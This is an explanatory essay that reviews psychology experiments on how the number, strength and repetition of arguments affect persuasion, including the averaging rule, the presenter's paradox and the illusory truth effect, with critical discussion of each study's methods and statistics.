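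Unequal effort remains a problem even when there is an opponent. In the exam debate, a judge who treats all twelve arguments as independent and equally strong should multiply the odds by 1.5 for each of the nine arguments for the exam and divide them by 1.5 for each of the three against, which gives about 11 to 1 for the exam. If the sides differ only in how long they spent preparing, those odds reflect that difference.

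### Repetition from a credible source

In the table above, eight restatements of an argument added nothing. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that repetition can still be good evidence when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

In their model, a source makes a series of statements, which it chooses from a pool of possible true and false ones. A credible source is more likely to choose any particular true statement than any particular false one, so it is also more likely to repeat the true one. If it is twice as likely to choose the true one, hearing a statement once raises the odds that it is true from 1:1 to 2:1. If the source chooses again and arrives at the same statement, the odds rise to 4:1, and after a third time they reach 8:1.

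This simplified calculation ignores what the listener can learn from the occasions when the source said something else. The full model includes this information, which explains why people might believe new statements less after hearing others repeated. If a reliable source had many chances to make a claim and never did, the listener has a slight reason to doubt the claim.

The probabilities in the example rise from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and 89, so each repetition adds less than the one before. Orchinik and colleagues list these shrinking gains among the established findings that their model captures, but other models produce them too. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes a person with limited capacity who judges a claim from a small sample of what a speaker might say. Statements that stand out are more likely to enter the sample. Repetition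 increases a statement's prominence by the logarithm of one plus the number of repetitions, so each repetition again adds less. In this model, belief rises as a side effect of limited sampling, whether or not the source deserves trust.

Orchinik and colleagues' account differs in the role it gives the source. If a source is never wrong, the first hearing is conclusive and repetition adds nothing. If it chooses true and false statements equally often, repetition carries no information. If it favours false ones, each repetition should make the listener more doubtful. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) instead models a source without credibility as leaving belief unchanged. That response makes sense if the source speaks at random, but a listener should believe the claim less if the source tends to lie.

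Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction on nearly 5,000 people, who saw 16 news headlines and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group and only four for the other. Participants later rated their belief in a mix of repeated and new headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief much less among people who had seen the mostly false set. Most of them showed no repetition effect, and some believed repeated headlines less than new ones.

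A second experiment, with 2,484 participants, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants said which of the two they trusted to tell the truth on important issues. Trust in the source predicted the size of the repetition effect better than the other features examined, such as how familiar or surprising a statement was.

People therefore seem to take some account of who is repeating a claim, but it is less clear that this made them more accurate in the first experiment. Half of the repeated headlines were true in both groups. Among the new headlines in the final test, three-quarters were true for the group with the better source and one-quarter for the other. Repeated headlines were thus less likely to be true than new ones in the group that trusted repetition more, and more likely to be true in the other group. Participants could hardly have known this, and they may have relied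 on a rule that works well outside the experiment, as Orchinik and colleagues propose. According to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, the rule might work because people tend to choose trustworthy friends and newspapers, which makes a statement they have met before more likely to be true than one they have not. Advertisers can exploit the same rule by repeating a misleading claim.

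Other findings fit the model less well. Ye and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect seems to appear regardless of the source. Orchinik and colleagues also expect a larger effect for implausible statements, but an earlier paper by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook is titled *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*. The model takes the source's credibility as given, although experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggest that repetition can raise it. A listener who trusts a speaker more because of repetition, and then believes the repeated claim because of that trust, is counting the same evidence twice.

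In a debate, the most doubtful assumption is that the source decides afresh what to say each time. A newspaper that returns to a story after further reporting has had a chance to discover any mistake, so its second report is some evidence that the first was right. The debater who says three times that the exam raises grades has checked nothing in between. Even if the debater is honest, the second and third statements were almost certain to follow the first whether or not the claim was true, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

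### Three speakers, or one speaker three times

For the number of arguments or their repetition to work as evidence, people must notice when several statements have a common origin. Harkins and Petty (1981) varied the number of speakers and the number of arguments separately. Students watched either one or three fellow students argue for comprehensive exams. Three speakers who each gave a different argument were more persuasive than one speaker who gave all three, or three speakers who gave the same one. A single speaker was no more persuasive with three arguments than with one.

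The evidence view would partly predict this pattern, because three people with three separate reasons are better evidence than one enthusiastic person. Harkins and Petty instead proposed that each new speaker prompts listeners to pay fresh attention and so think more about each argument. They found that three speakers were less persuasive than one when the arguments were weak, which supports this explanation. If listeners had treated each additional speaker as a vote for the exam, they would have agreed more with three speakers than with one, however weak the arguments.

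Independence does seem to affect how much people think. In later experiments, several sources prompted more thought than one only if the experimenters described them as independent or as having different perspectives. But attention can also increase when the speakers are plainly connected, like the narrators of a fundraising video, who all work for the same project. In *More Voices Persuade*, Chang, Mukherjee and Chattopadhyay (2023) studied more than 11,000 crowdfunding videos, along with advertisements and controlled experiments. They concluded that using several narrators in turn makes a message more persuasive because viewers attend to it more closely.

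*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) provides the clearest evidence that people fail to allow for several statements coming from the same source. In its first experiment, 177 students read comments from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some read one comment from a homeowner named Jim, some read three similar comments from Jim, and some read the same three comments attributed to Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how many homeowners in the state supported preservation.

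| Comments | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| One from Jim | 57% |
| Three from Jim | 66% |
| One each from Jim, Mark and John | 72% |

Jim's second and third comments give almost no information about what other homeowners think, yet they raised the estimate by nine percentage points. Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person's repetition had on average 90 per cent of the influence of three different people. That figure appears to compare the estimates, and by this measure even a single comment from Jim would have 79 per cent of the influence of three people. Measured by the increase over a single comment, Jim's repetition had about 60 per cent of the effect of three people, so participants did discount it, but far too little.

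Some computer models of belief discount repetition by the same source. In one model, described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), belief grows logarithmically as a single source repeats a claim but linearly as new sources confirm it.

Weaver and colleagues asked participants how many people they had heard from, and the results were much the same among the 137 who answered correctly. This suggests that the results weren't simply due to participants losing track of who said what. Roggeveen and Johar, two marketing researchers, discuss whether a similar mistake explains the illusory truth effect, with people attributing repeated statements to different sources and taking this as a sign of wide agreement.

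Participants might instead have reasoned that Jim would repeat himself only if he knew the group agreed, which would be a real but shaky inference. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian party, arguing that it should take a more moderate position. Some students saw the message three times, apparently because of a quirk of the email software. These students estimated support within the party at 44 per cent, compared with 38 per cent among students who saw the message once. The difference remained among those who knew that the copies were identical and came from one person. A software fault is not evidence of an opinion's popularity, so the evidence view does not explain this result well.

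Weaver and colleagues propose that repetition makes an opinion come to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that they have heard the opinion widely. In one experiment, students who had read three comments about open land recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", faster than those who had read one. Students who recognised the words faster also gave higher estimates of support. However, controlling for recognition speed reduced the statistical link between repetition and the estimates only from .17 to .14, so this measure accounts for a small part of the effect.

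Repetition mattered less when people knew something about the group. Repeating the same plea for moderation on abortion raised estimates of support from 43 to 63 per cent when the speaker belonged to the invented Belgian party, but estimates stayed at around 40 per cent when the speaker was a US Republican. Weaver and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge may also explain why one speaker's three arguments did not help in Harkins and Petty's study, since students presumably knew that their peers disliked exams. Another difference is that Harkins and Petty asked students for their own opinions rather than for estimates of support, and someone can overestimate how many people support a policy without supporting it.

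Knowledge protected participants only briefly. Weaver and colleagues showed comments in favour of professional schools to students at Princeton, where most students opposed creating them. The participants then estimated student support for the schools on a scale from 1 to 7, either immediately or after reading an unrelated article for about five minutes.

| Comments | Estimate at once | Estimate after five minutes |
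|---|---|---|
| One from one student | 3.83 | 3.55 |
| Three from one student | 3.48 | 4.37 |
| One each from three students | 3.96 | 4.66 |

Weaver and colleagues conclude that people can initially correct for repetition but lose this ability as they forget why an opinion feels familiar. Yet participants who answered immediately gave no higher estimates when the comments came from three students than when they came from one, even though three supporters are better evidence than one. These participants may have relied on what they already knew about Princeton and ignored all the comments, rather than correcting for a common source.

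## The view that weak arguments lower the average

A debater who expects judges to count arguments, or to treat their number as evidence, has reason to offer as many as possible. If judges instead average the strength of the arguments, this can backfire because weak arguments lower the average.

### The averaging rule

The psychologist Norman Anderson developed the rule to describe how people combine separate pieces of information into one judgment, for example when they form an impression of a stranger from a list of traits. For a persuasive message, the rule is

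attitude = (w<sub>0</sub>s<sub>0</sub> + Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>) / (w<sub>0</sub> + Σ w<sub>i</sub>).

Each argument has a value, s<sub>i</sub>, the point on the attitude scale towards which it pulls, and a weight, w<sub>i</sub>, its importance to the person judging. Σ means the sum over all the arguments. The initial attitude, s<sub>0</sub>, has its own weight, w<sub>0</sub>. Birnbaum (1974) describes s<sub>0</sub> as the impression a person would have without any information.

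Suppose a judge rates the exam from 0 to 10, starts at a neutral 5, and gives the initial attitude and every argument the same weight. One strong argument with a value of 9 moves the judge to (5 + 9) / 2 = 7.0. The debater then adds three more arguments, either weak ones with a value of 6 or moderate ones with a value of 8:

- with three weak arguments, (5 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 6.4
- with three moderate arguments, (5 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 5 = 7.6

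A judge who adds instead of averaging would respond differently. If each argument moves this judge by half its distance from neutral, the strong argument again leads to 7.0. Each weak argument is one point above neutral, so it adds half a point, and together the weak arguments bring the judge to 8.5. The moderate arguments would bring the judge to 11.5, which is beyond the end of the scale, so a realistic adding rule needs a ceiling. Both rules predict that moderate arguments help, but only the adding rule predicts that weak ones do too.

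The averaging rule also shows how good an argument must be to help. If the judge's current attitude is A, with a total weight of W behind it, an argument with value s and weight w changes the attitude to

A + (s − A) × w / (W + w).

A new argument raises a judge's rating only if its value, s, is greater than the current average, A. A weak argument with a value of 6 raises a neutral judge's rating from 5 to 5.5 but lowers the rating of a judge who is already at 7. Each further argument of the same value lowers that rating by less, from 7.0 to 6.7, then 6.5, then 6.4, and the rating can never fall below 6.

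Under averaging, more arguments of equal strength still increase persuasion. One argument with a value of 9 moves the judge's attitude to 7.0, three move it to 8.0 and nine to 8.6, because the initial attitude's share of the total weight falls from a half to a tenth. Averaging is therefore compatible with the 1984 finding that nine strong arguments persuade people more than three do.

The initial term also makes the rule harder to test. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, note that researchers have no general method for handling it, and that an experiment often has more unknown weights and values than equations to determine them. These unknowns can change the predictions. For example, if the judge's initial attitude had the weight of four arguments, the strong argument would move the judge's attitude only to 5.8, and the three weak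 ones would then raise it to 5.9. An experimenter who finds that weak arguments helped could always reconcile that result with the rule by supposing that the participants' initial opinions had a large weight.

### Weak and moderate additions

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments that compared adding and averaging. Participants read a short text in German, such as a Facebook post by an invented city councillor, and rated a proposal on five-point scales such as bad to good. The text gave one strong argument, either alone or with three or four weak ones, which described small but real benefits. For a swimming pool renovation, the strong argument was that a new heating system would reduce energy use and air pollution, and a weak one was that workers would remove scratches from the tiles.

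| Study and proposal | People analysed | Strong argument alone | Strong plus weak | Strong plus moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: renovate a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | – |
| 1b: reroute a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| 2: renovate a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| 3: annual health check for young adults | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Weak arguments lowered support in three of the experiments. In study 1a they raised it, and Obermaier and Koch concluded that that study's weak arguments were not weak enough. Readers rated the strength of an extra window, better lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5. The railway arguments, such as a less curvy route, scored between 2.5 and 3.2, a modest difference. The paper gives the gap between strong and weak arguments in study 1a as 0.78 in one place and about 1.0 in another, both smaller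 than the gap of 1.31 in study 1b.

Study 3 tested this explanation directly. In a pretest, 55 students rated 21 arguments for the health check. The experimenters chose three very weak arguments, all rated below 2, including a free video about cholesterol and a chance to break one's daily routine. They also chose three moderate ones, rated between 3.2 and 3.5, such as dietary advice and long-term savings for the health system. Participants who read the moderate additions ended almost a point higher than those who read the weak ones. Both groups read four arguments, so the number of arguments cannot explain the difference.

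Obermaier and Koch interpret these results to mean that people add when the extra arguments are moderate and average when they are clearly weak. Anderson's rule can produce both patterns without people switching methods, as the figures of 7.6 and 6.4 in the example show. But the rule does not fit the results easily if the strength ratings are used as the arguments' values. The moderate arguments in study 3 were rated below 3.56, the level of support that the strong argument produced by itself, so adding them should have lowered support slightly. Instead, support rose by half a point. These ratings therefore can't be used to predict which arguments will help. The mismatch does not refute the rule, because the strength of an argument and the appeal of a health check are different things, even on scales with the same numbers.

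Studies 1a and 1b also included groups who read only the weak arguments. Their average support was 3.49 in study 1a and 2.70 in study 1b. In study 1b, the average for all four arguments fell between the averages for the strong argument and the weak ones, as averaging would predict, but it was much closer to the average for the strong argument. If the initial attitude is left out, the single strong argument had about 73 per cent of the weight, and the three weak ones shared the rest. In study 1a, the combined message produced more support than either the strong argument or the weak ones alone. An average of the two parts could not be higher than both, so the averaging rule could explain this result only if people's initial attitudes were well below both, and the experimenters did not measure initial attitudes.

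The experiments were also small, with 36 to 62 people in each group. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. This is a strange choice for study 1a, where they had not predicted whether support would rise or fall. Rough two-tailed tests based on the published means and standard deviations give a *p*-value of about .08 for the drop in study 1b, which is not significant by the usual standard of .05, and values between about .02 and .04 for the other changes.

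The weak arguments always came before the strong one. Obermaier and Koch point out that this order might have made the strong argument look better by contrast, in which case the experiments underestimate the harm. Readers might also have lost interest before they reached the strong one, which would exaggerate the harm. The experimenters chose topics that mattered little to the participants, so the results conflict with the ELM's prediction that longer lists of arguments are more persuasive to uninvolved people.

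### Arguments that provoke objections

The ELM predicts that weak arguments can damage a strong case when readers are involved. Friedrich and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Argument Integration and Attitude Change* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*), using a message in favour of comprehensive exams. They independently varied readers' involvement, the number of strong arguments and the number of weak ones. Earlier studies had conflicting results, but this one clearly supported the prediction that weak arguments suppress attitude change. The thoughts participants listed suggested that they had combined favourable reactions to some arguments with unfavourable reactions to others.

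Weak arguments might reduce persuasion by making the strong ones look worse. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) describes how this could happen with one of the weak exam arguments, which likened requiring only graduate students to take exams to racial discrimination. A reader might decide that anyone who argues this way is unreliable, and then distrust the speaker's other arguments too.

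Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, ran two experiments to test whether weak arguments make strong ones less persuasive in this way. If they do, order should matter, because a strong argument that comes first has already had its effect. Order made no difference to attitudes or to people's ratings of the arguments. A message with only weak arguments also led people to reject positions they had previously held. Friedrich and Smith concluded that weak arguments are harmful in themselves. The second experiment produced the same pattern without asking anyone to rate the arguments, so the ratings had not caused it by making people more critical. These results also make the fixed order in Obermaier and Koch's experiments less of a concern.

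Because arguments that provoke objections can hurt a case under either rule, these findings cannot tell averaging from adding.

### Mildly good reasons

Weaver, Hock and Garcia looked for mildly good reasons in real public campaigns, whose writers presumably expected each reason to help. One campaign, from the US National Institutes of Health, listed ten reasons to stop smoking, ranging from a lower risk of heart attack to better-smelling clothes. Some participants saw the whole list, and others saw only its strongest reasons. The table gives their average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

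| Message and measure | Participants | All ten reasons | Strongest reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: inclination to quit | 34 smokers | 3.90 | 5.36 (two reasons) |
| Voting: likelihood of voting | 107 students | 5.54 | 6.25 (three reasons) |
| University of Michigan: how convincing the advertisement was | 223 online participants | 4.01 | 4.48 (one reason) |

The shorter list was more persuasive every time. In the smoking study, participants rated the additional reasons as fairly serious, with an average of 5.79 out of 7, compared with 6.61 for the two strongest. An argument of that quality would probably persuade someone a little by itself, so these results are harder than Friedrich and colleagues' to reconcile with the view that people add up the strength of each argument.

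However, the long lists may have done worse because people skimmed them, rather than because their reasons were weaker on average. Nobody in these studies read ten strong reasons, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. There was also no group who read only the milder reasons, which would have shown whether those reasons persuaded anyone. The smoking study was very small, and only about 7 per cent of the students who received the voting survey completed it.

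In another study, 54 students who wanted to be fit read either ten reasons to exercise or the three best ones. They also completed a questionnaire measuring need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking. Among those with high scores, the likelihood of exercising averaged 4.99 after three reasons and 3.66 after ten. Among those with low scores, it averaged 4.21 after three and 4.62 after ten, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Skimming is a less convincing explanation here, since people who enjoy thinking should be the most likely to read all ten reasons. Averaging seems to require some attention, because people must notice that an argument is mediocre before it can lower their opinion.

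### The presenter's paradox

Most people do not expect others to average. Weaver, Hock and Garcia asked 51 University of Michigan students whether an advertisement for their university should give ten reasons or only the best one, and 83 per cent chose ten. People who assemble an offer tend to include everything favourable, while people who judge it may like it less as a result. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012), an earlier paper reporting seven studies, gave this mismatch its name.

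In one of those studies, students said they would pay an average of $108.80 a night for a hotel room when the advertisement mentioned only a five-star pool, and $92.45 when it also mentioned a three-star restaurant. Of the students who played the hotel's owner, 72 per cent chose to advertise both. In another study, students rated the generosity of a $1,750 scholarship at 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and at 3.34 when it included an extra $15 for textbooks.

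Students could reasonably infer from a mediocre restaurant that other parts of the hotel were mediocre too. This explanation is less plausible for the scholarship, because adding $15 does not reduce the value of the other $1,750. A simple dislike of longer offers does not explain the effect either. When *The Presenter's Paradox* compared a hotel that had both a five-star pool and a five-star restaurant with one that had only the pool, people offered slightly more for the hotel with both. However, the comparison involved only about 20 people and the difference was not significant, so it does not rule out a small penalty for length.

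Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz explain that the mismatch arises because a presenter evaluates each item separately, while a judge has to form an impression of the whole. In support, they found that judgments looked more like adding when people were told to memorise the separate parts of the scholarship, and more like averaging when they were told to form a general impression. A debate judge who records each argument separately might therefore be less likely to average than one who waits until the end to assess the whole case.

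Weaver, Hock and Garcia had thought that people might add up arguments, even though they averaged the features of products such as scholarships and hotels, because one argument may have no bearing on another. Whether smoking makes a car smell, for example, does not affect whether it causes lung cancer, whereas a hotel's restaurant does affect the value of a stay there. The researchers' results suggest that listing reasons together can be enough to make people judge them as a whole.

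### Mistake or inference?

Averaging conflicts with Bayes' theorem. Even a very weak independent argument for the exam should raise the judge's confidence, so a judge who becomes less confident has made a mistake, unless the judge also learns something from the argument that counts against the exam.

Psychologists have had a similar debate about the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described it in 1981. For example, people might expect high grades from a student who studies 30 hours a week, but expect lower grades after learning the student's favourite colour. Weaver, Hock and Garcia distinguish this from their own finding, because a minor benefit of giving up smoking is still relevant. The distinction is less clear for Obermaier and Koch's third study, because they suggest readers may have considered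 the weakest arguments irrelevant.

One explanation of dilution is that people assume others tell them things for a reason. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that everyday rules of communication lead listeners to treat whatever they hear as relevant. In its experiment, participants read positive or negative information about a product, which influenced them less when the experimenters added uninformative details. On this account, listeners misjudge how relevant the details are, but may then combine them sensibly with the other information.

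*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also questions whether people combine evidence badly. Earlier research mainly tested whether people's judgments became weaker when they received uninformative evidence. Participants in this study gave likelihood ratios in simple visual tasks, so the experimenters could compare each answer with the correct one. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to inference. A judge who hears one excellent argument for the exam may similarly assume that the debater has others just as good. Hearing three poor arguments would correct that assumption, and the judge would reasonably become less confident.

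If judges lower their opinion for this reason, how much they lower it should depend on what they believe about the debater. Weak arguments should count against someone who had weeks to prepare and could choose the best of many, but judges can infer little from them if the rules required exactly four arguments. Simple averaging predicts the same drop in both cases. The experiments with scholarships and lists of reasons did not vary how the speaker had chosen what to include, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

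### Too many good claims

Even good arguments may become less persuasive if there are too many of them. In *When three charms but four alarms*, Shu and Carlson (2014) studied how many positive claims an advertiser or politician should make. According to a summary by CBIA, a business association in Connecticut, three claims created a better impression than two, and a better one than four or more. Carlson attributes the decline to scepticism, since people who notice that someone is trying to persuade them may start to discount all the claims.

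Averaging does not predict this loss. A fourth claim as good as the first three should raise the average a little, because it reduces the weight of the initial attitude. The loss would instead come from what people conclude about the speaker. The Rotman School of Management describes a related hypothesis, that a restaurant review with ten reasons may look biased if most reviewers give three. By the same reasoning, a judge who is used to debaters with nine arguments may see nothing suspicious in a fourth.

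The limit of three does not always hold. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among consumers who did not form mental images of what they read. Nordmo and Selart cite a 1965 experiment by Stewart in which people liked a person more with each positive trait added to the description, up to the fourth and last. They were judging a description rather than a sales pitch, which may be why the fourth trait did not make them suspicious.

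### One case or two side by side

Almost all the experiments that support averaging asked people to judge a single message, whereas a debate judge compares two. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia (2018) found in four studies that people average when they evaluate one package of information by itself but add when they evaluate two together. When law professors assessed candidates for a faculty job, adding publications in middle-ranking journals to one in a higher-ranking journal made a candidate look worse to professors who saw only that candidate, but better to those who could compare two.

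Weaver and Garcia attribute the reversal to a change in what people use for comparison. A judge who sees only one CV may compare the lesser publications with the best one. A judge who sees two CVs can notice that one candidate has publications the other lacks. In another of their studies, each mildly favourable item lowered evaluations by a similar amount when people judged one package, and raised them by a similar amount when people compared two. The steady losses differ from Anderson's rule with equal weights, under which each further weak item should lower evaluations less than the one before.

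If the same reversal occurs with arguments, adding weak ones would hurt a debater when the judge scores the speech on its own but help when the judge compares it with an opponent's shorter list. However, Weaver and Garcia studied CVs and product bundles, which did not contain objections to one another. In a debate, an opponent can spend the whole reply on the weakest of nine arguments.

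## The view that repetition works through familiarity

The familiarity view predicts that repeating a claim makes it more persuasive, because people find a familiar claim easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The averaging rule predicts no effect, and a judge who weighs evidence should learn little from hearing the same person repeat a claim. If the familiarity view is right, a debater who fears that extra arguments will lower the average could benefit from repeating a good one instead.

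### How experimenters found the effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how confident they were that each one was true or false. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples: the true statement that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and the false one that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the others stayed the same, so the participants had not simply become more trusting with practice.

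In most later experiments, participants rate truth only once, minutes or weeks after they first read the statements. During that first reading, they often do a simple task, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Experimenters usually vary which statements each participant reads in the first session, so that a statement familiar to one participant is new to another. The repeated statements are then no more likely to be true than the new ones, so participants who believe them more are responding to something other than their content.

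### The size of the effect

Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies, with 31,184 total participants. Their estimate of *g* = 0.37 has a 95 per cent confidence interval (range of plausible values) from 0.30 to 0.44. They excluded studies in which participants had seen a statement several times before rating it, so the estimate is for the effect of a single earlier exposure.

The estimate includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely but evenly around the true effect. If researchers mainly publish the small studies that find an effect, low results will be missing and the average will be too high. Ye and colleagues had reason to suspect this bias, because 96 per cent of the studies in an earlier review had reported a statistically significant effect. When they plotted each result against its precision,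 they found many small studies with significant positive results but few with null results.

Their correction fits a line through the results:

*g* = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × SE².

SE is the standard error, which measures how imprecise a study's estimate is. The corrected estimate is b<sub>0</sub>, the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. If b<sub>0</sub> is 0.37 and b<sub>1</sub> is 2, a large study with a standard error of 0.1 would report an effect of 0.39 on average, and a small one with a standard error of 0.3 would report 0.55, although the true effect is the same.

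This method becomes less accurate when the true effect varies a lot from study to study, as it does here. Ye and colleagues' estimate of this variation implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the average, so true effects could plausibly range from about −0.5 to 1.25. The effect depends a good deal on the conditions of each experiment, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

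### What changes the effect

The table gives the average effect under different conditions.

| Feature | Condition | *g* | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Truth of the statement | True | 0.46 | 83 |
| | False | 0.33 | 81 |
| | Impossible to verify | 0.31 | 12 |
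| Wording the second time | Exact | 0.36 | 350 |
| | Reworded | 0.63 | 16 |
| Delay before the test | None | 0.46 | 135 |
| | Up to a day | 0.33 | 138 |
| | Two days to a week | 0.36 | 47 |
| | More than a week | 0.25 | 41 |
| Task at first exposure | Judging truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| | Unrelated task | 0.42 | 213 |
| | Reading or listening only | 0.47 | 73 |
| Warning at first exposure | Some statements may be false | 0.34 | 163 |
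| | No warning | 0.44 | 41 |
| Cue at first exposure | Statement marked as false | −0.18 | 40 |
| | No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| | Statement marked as true | 0.70 | 33 |

These averages come from different studies, which may also differ in other ways. When Ye and colleagues controlled for the other features, the truth of the statement, its wording and a general warning made no reliable difference. Headlines produced a smaller effect than trivia, perhaps because researchers had not chosen headlines whose truth was uncertain, or because the look of a social media post makes readers wary.

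The effect of repetition varied most with what happened when people first encountered a statement. Judging its truth at that point almost removed the effect. Yet Hasher and colleagues' participants judged truth in every session and still came to believe the repeated statements more. This may be because the sessions in that 1977 experiment were two weeks apart, and Ye and colleagues report that the protection from judging truth early seems to wear off after about two days.

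Marking a statement as false reversed the effect on average, so that people believed the repeated statement less than a new one. Doubtful wording ("it is unlikely that..."), a source that participants knew to be unreliable, and corrections after the statement all reduced the effect. Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the statement, did not reliably reduce it, but only five results concerned labels.

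The share of true statements in an experiment also made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the rational model of repetition, in which people should trust repetition less when the source is often wrong. Participants can seldom tell which obscure trivia statements are false, so in most of these experiments they had no way to learn how reliable the source was. Orchinik and colleagues' experiments with headlines gave participants a better chance to learn this.

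Henderson and colleagues varied the delay within one experiment, *The Trajectory of Truth*. This is a better way to learn about delay than comparing separate studies, which may also use different materials. Participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them alongside new ones on four occasions. In data from 567 people, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale immediately afterwards, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The effect was largest when participants had just read the statements and could most easily recognise them. A judge who decides at the end of a debate is in a similar position, having just heard the arguments.

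### Nine exposures, or twenty-seven

Politicians and advertisers repeat their claims many times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. One statement was that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days. Each time they saw a statement, participants rated how interesting it was. A week later, they rated the truth of the same statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

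| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The largest gain came from encountering a statement once before the truth test. In the first experiment, this added 0.51 points, and the next eight exposures together added 0.42.

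Hassan and Barber conclude that belief rises logarithmically with repetition, going up by the same amount each time the number of exposures, plus one, doubles. A logarithmic curve fit the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments, but the ratings seem to level off sooner than the curve does. If the first exposure adds 0.62 points, as it did in the second experiment, a logarithmic curve would add about 1.4 points over the next eight exposures and 0.9 over the eighteen after that. The actual gains were 0.52 and 0.09. Hassan and Barber also note that ratings seemed to approach a ceiling after nine exposures, although a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

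The experiment comes close to separating the effect of familiarity from the effect of evidence. The experimenters told participants in advance that some statements would appear more than once, and the repetitions used the same words and came from the same source. Nothing about them suggested that anyone had checked the statements again. Participants may still have trusted repeated claims out of habit, but they had no good reason to do so here.

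These participants had no particular reason to think that anyone was trying to persuade them, but a judge knows that a debater is. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to increase belief in the claim, but also to reduce it by making readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. A debater who makes the same claim seven times may therefore gain less than the trivia experiments suggest.

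### Absurd statements

For many years researchers assumed that repetition affects belief only when people are unsure whether a statement is true. Some experiments seemed to confirm such a limit, since repetition did not raise belief in statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook offered a different explanation, which Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) describe in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* Repetition may increase belief in every statement by the same small amount. Someone who is almost certain that the Earth is not a square would still answer "false" after that increase, so it would not show up in true-or-false answers. People who were undecided before the repetition are more likely to change their answer.

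Lacassagne and colleagues tested this with a finer scale, from −50 for definitely false to 50 for definitely true, and with five earlier exposures instead of one. Their 232 participants rated 16 highly implausible statements, such as the claim that elephants run faster than cheetahs. New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. Repetition raised the ratings slightly, but people still thought the statements were false.

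Only 53 per cent of participants rated the repeated statements higher than the new ones, while 19 per cent showed no difference and 28 per cent rated the repeated statements lower. Lacassagne and colleagues infer that some people are more prone to the effect than others. They may be right, but each person rated only eight repeated statements and eight new ones, so some would have rated the repeated statements lower by chance even if repetition affected everyone equally.

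The result matters more for a debater's doubtful claims than for absurd ones. A two-point shift on a hundred-point scale will not persuade a judge that the Earth is square, but a similar shift could decide a question on which the judge is evenly divided.

### Opinions

Many claims in a debate are opinions, such as the claim that comprehensive exams are the fairest test of a degree. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) reports three experiments on whether repetition makes opinions seem truer. The opinions included general ones, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and political ones, such as that the death penalty is among the best deterrents for violent crime.

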